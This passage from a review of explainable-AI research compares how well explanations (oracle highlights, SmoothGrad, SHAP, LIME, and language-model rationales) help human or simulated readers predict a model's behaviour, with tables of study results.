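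Some participants saw highlights from two real methods. Others saw "oracle" highlights that the researchers drew by simple rules, so that most images with the same answer had the same pattern.

| Explanation | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| Oracle, in practice only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, in practice and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |
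| SmoothGrad, in practice and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |

No explanation made a statistically significant difference, even when the oracle highlights were on screen during the test. People who used SmoothGrad, a gradient-based method, did about 19 points worse at choosing a network, which was the effect closest to significance.

The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The scores and margins of error are consistent with groups of only six people each, and a gain of 11 points from the oracle would matter if it were real. The participants' descriptions are more informative about why good highlights might fail. Asked how the two networks differed, 42% of people with oracle highlights mentioned the false alarms on cars or other vehicles, against 17% of people with no highlights. The effect was reversed in the blurring task, where the network almost never changed its classification of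 a picture that it had classified as having no train or bus. Five-sixths of the people without highlights noticed this, but only a third of those with the oracle and an eighth of those with real highlights did. People who had highlights throughout tended to read each picture's highlights separately and look less for patterns across pictures.

### Turning an explanation into a predictor

If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, a program should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. Selbæk and Hammer turned this idea into a score. For SHAP, they collected each feature's SHAP values across many cases and averaged them over similar feature values to get one curve per feature. To predict a case the explanation did not cover, the program finds the point on each curve that matches the case's feature value and adds these results to a constant. The result has the same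 form as a generalized additive model, but the curves come from averaging SHAP values instead of fitting the data.

The table shows how well some of these predictors and some ordinary models predicted the true outcomes. AUC is the probability that a predictor gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
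| Black box, average of four types | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP scores | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Built from LIME scores | 0.845 |

Only one of the four types of black box was a neural network. LIME scored low partly because its default settings shrink its weights. It accounted for 54% of the variation in the black box's predictions, and for 76% after the researchers rescaled its curves.

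Selbæk and Hammer think these results count somewhat against Rudin's case for readable models. A user who keeps the black box and adds SHAP gets the most accurate predictions, and the explanation contains nearly as much information about the outcome as the additive model does. But the comparison can also support Rudin. The additive model's curves are exact, and using it instead of the black box lowers AUC by less than 0.02. Single-feature curves of the black box also can't show interactions, which account for much of its advantage, so someone who reads them learns mostly about the part that a readable model could have matched.

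The test also doesn't account for the limits of a human reader. One of the datasets, on spam email, has 57 features, and the program reads 57 curves and adds them without error. But people in the apartment experiments did worse with eight visible weights than with none. A linear model with 50,000 weights would score almost perfectly on this test, because adding up its contributions reproduces its output. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that an explanation spread over forty features could score well and still be useless in practice. Their score measures how much information an explanation contains, which limits what a person could learn from it, but not how much a person will learn.

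### Simulated readers with human limits

One way to narrow the gap is to build human limits into the program. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) simulated users, making explicit assumptions about how they learn and remember. In separate tasks, the simulated users had to predict a model's output, predict the effect of a change, and check whether the model had used a forbidden feature such as gender. The researchers generated explanations with different properties, found which properties helped the simulated users, and then ran the experiment with people.

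The simulations correctly predicted the results. Faithfulness mattered for predicting the output and for catching forbidden features. Robustness, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations, mattered for predicting the effect of a change. How much a short explanation helped depended on how much effort the user could put in.

A linear model's weights do well on all of this if the list is short. They are faithful and perfectly robust, because they never change from one input to the next. LIME's weights can lack both properties. However, the simulated users most closely resembled the best-performing people, so a designer who relied on them alone might choose an explanation that suits only capable users. Nofshin and colleagues use simulation to decide which explanations are worth testing on people, and don't propose it as a replacement for those tests.

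### Language models that ignore the explanation

Language models are a tempting substitute for human readers because they can cheaply answer thousands of questions about any explanation. Poché and colleagues, whose dummy explanation outscored real ones by naming the predicted class, also ran tests with the class names visible. They showed language models examples of a text classifier's behaviour, with or without explanations, and asked them to predict its answers to new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 50%.

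On several datasets, simulators scored above 70% when given only a description of the task and the class names. To do so, they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Different language models apparently misclassify the same texts. In these cases, explanations added little. On film reviews from IMDb, the simulators' answers matched the true labels nearly 100% of the time, regardless of what information they were given.

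The content of an explanation sometimes made no difference. For a classifier that sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". The average score was 71.2% with either explanation. The simulator generally made worse predictions when explicitly told to imitate the classifier.

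Poché and colleagues conclude that simulators mostly solve the task themselves and adjust their answers only slightly, if at all, in response to the explanation, just as a person might ignore the model and give the true answer. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The researchers therefore recommend unfamiliar or difficult tasks, more test items on which the classifier is wrong, and several different simulators. Their simulators were language models with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. Stronger ones might make more use of the explanation, but they might also be better at solving the task without it.

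### When the network explains itself in words

A deep network that produces language can write its own explanation, which no linear model can do, and the reader doesn't have to multiply weights or interpret colours. Hong and Roth compared these written rationales with feature attributions that they had turned into sentences, for example by stating which sentence of a passage the model mainly relied on. Their counterfactual test covered three small open models from 2024 and 1,204 pairs of questions, and used the language model GPT-5 mini as the predictor. The table shows the range of GPT-5 mini's accuracy gains across the three models, in percentage points.

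| Explanation | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluency did not help. A language model's smooth rewrite of the attribution produced a far smaller gain than a stiff template that quoted the influential sentence. Single words were useless here, although most studies have explained linear models and BERT with lists of single words. Answering a question about a passage depends on how words combine, so this result is weak evidence about how useful a word list would be for sorting reviews.

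The large gain from step-by-step reasoning is hard to interpret because the reasoning contains information about the passage as well as about the model. One passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine. A model's reasoning included the fact that the passage didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and GPT-5 mini then correctly predicted that the model, like any careful reader of the passage, would decline to say when that office opened.

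Hong and Roth measured this by swapping explanations between models. Reasoning written by Meta's Llama 3 raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting the other two models' answers. This suggests that roughly three-quarters of the gain came from help with the questions and a quarter from information about Llama. Similarly, someone who reads a chatbot's reasoning and then correctly predicts its next answer may have learned more about the subject than about the chatbot.

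A language model produces text from left to right, so a rationale that comes after the answer can't have influenced it. Reasoning that comes before the answer can influence it, because the model takes that reasoning as input, but the model doesn't have to follow it. Anyone can check a linear model's explanation by adding up the weights, but written reasoning can't be checked this way.

No people took part in this comparison, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely a language model's predictions match what human readers would understand. A test with people could use the same swap as a control. One group would read the network's own reasoning, another would read a different network's reasoning about the same questions, and both would predict the first network's answers to new questions. Only the amount by which the first group was more accurate than the second would count as understanding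 of that network.
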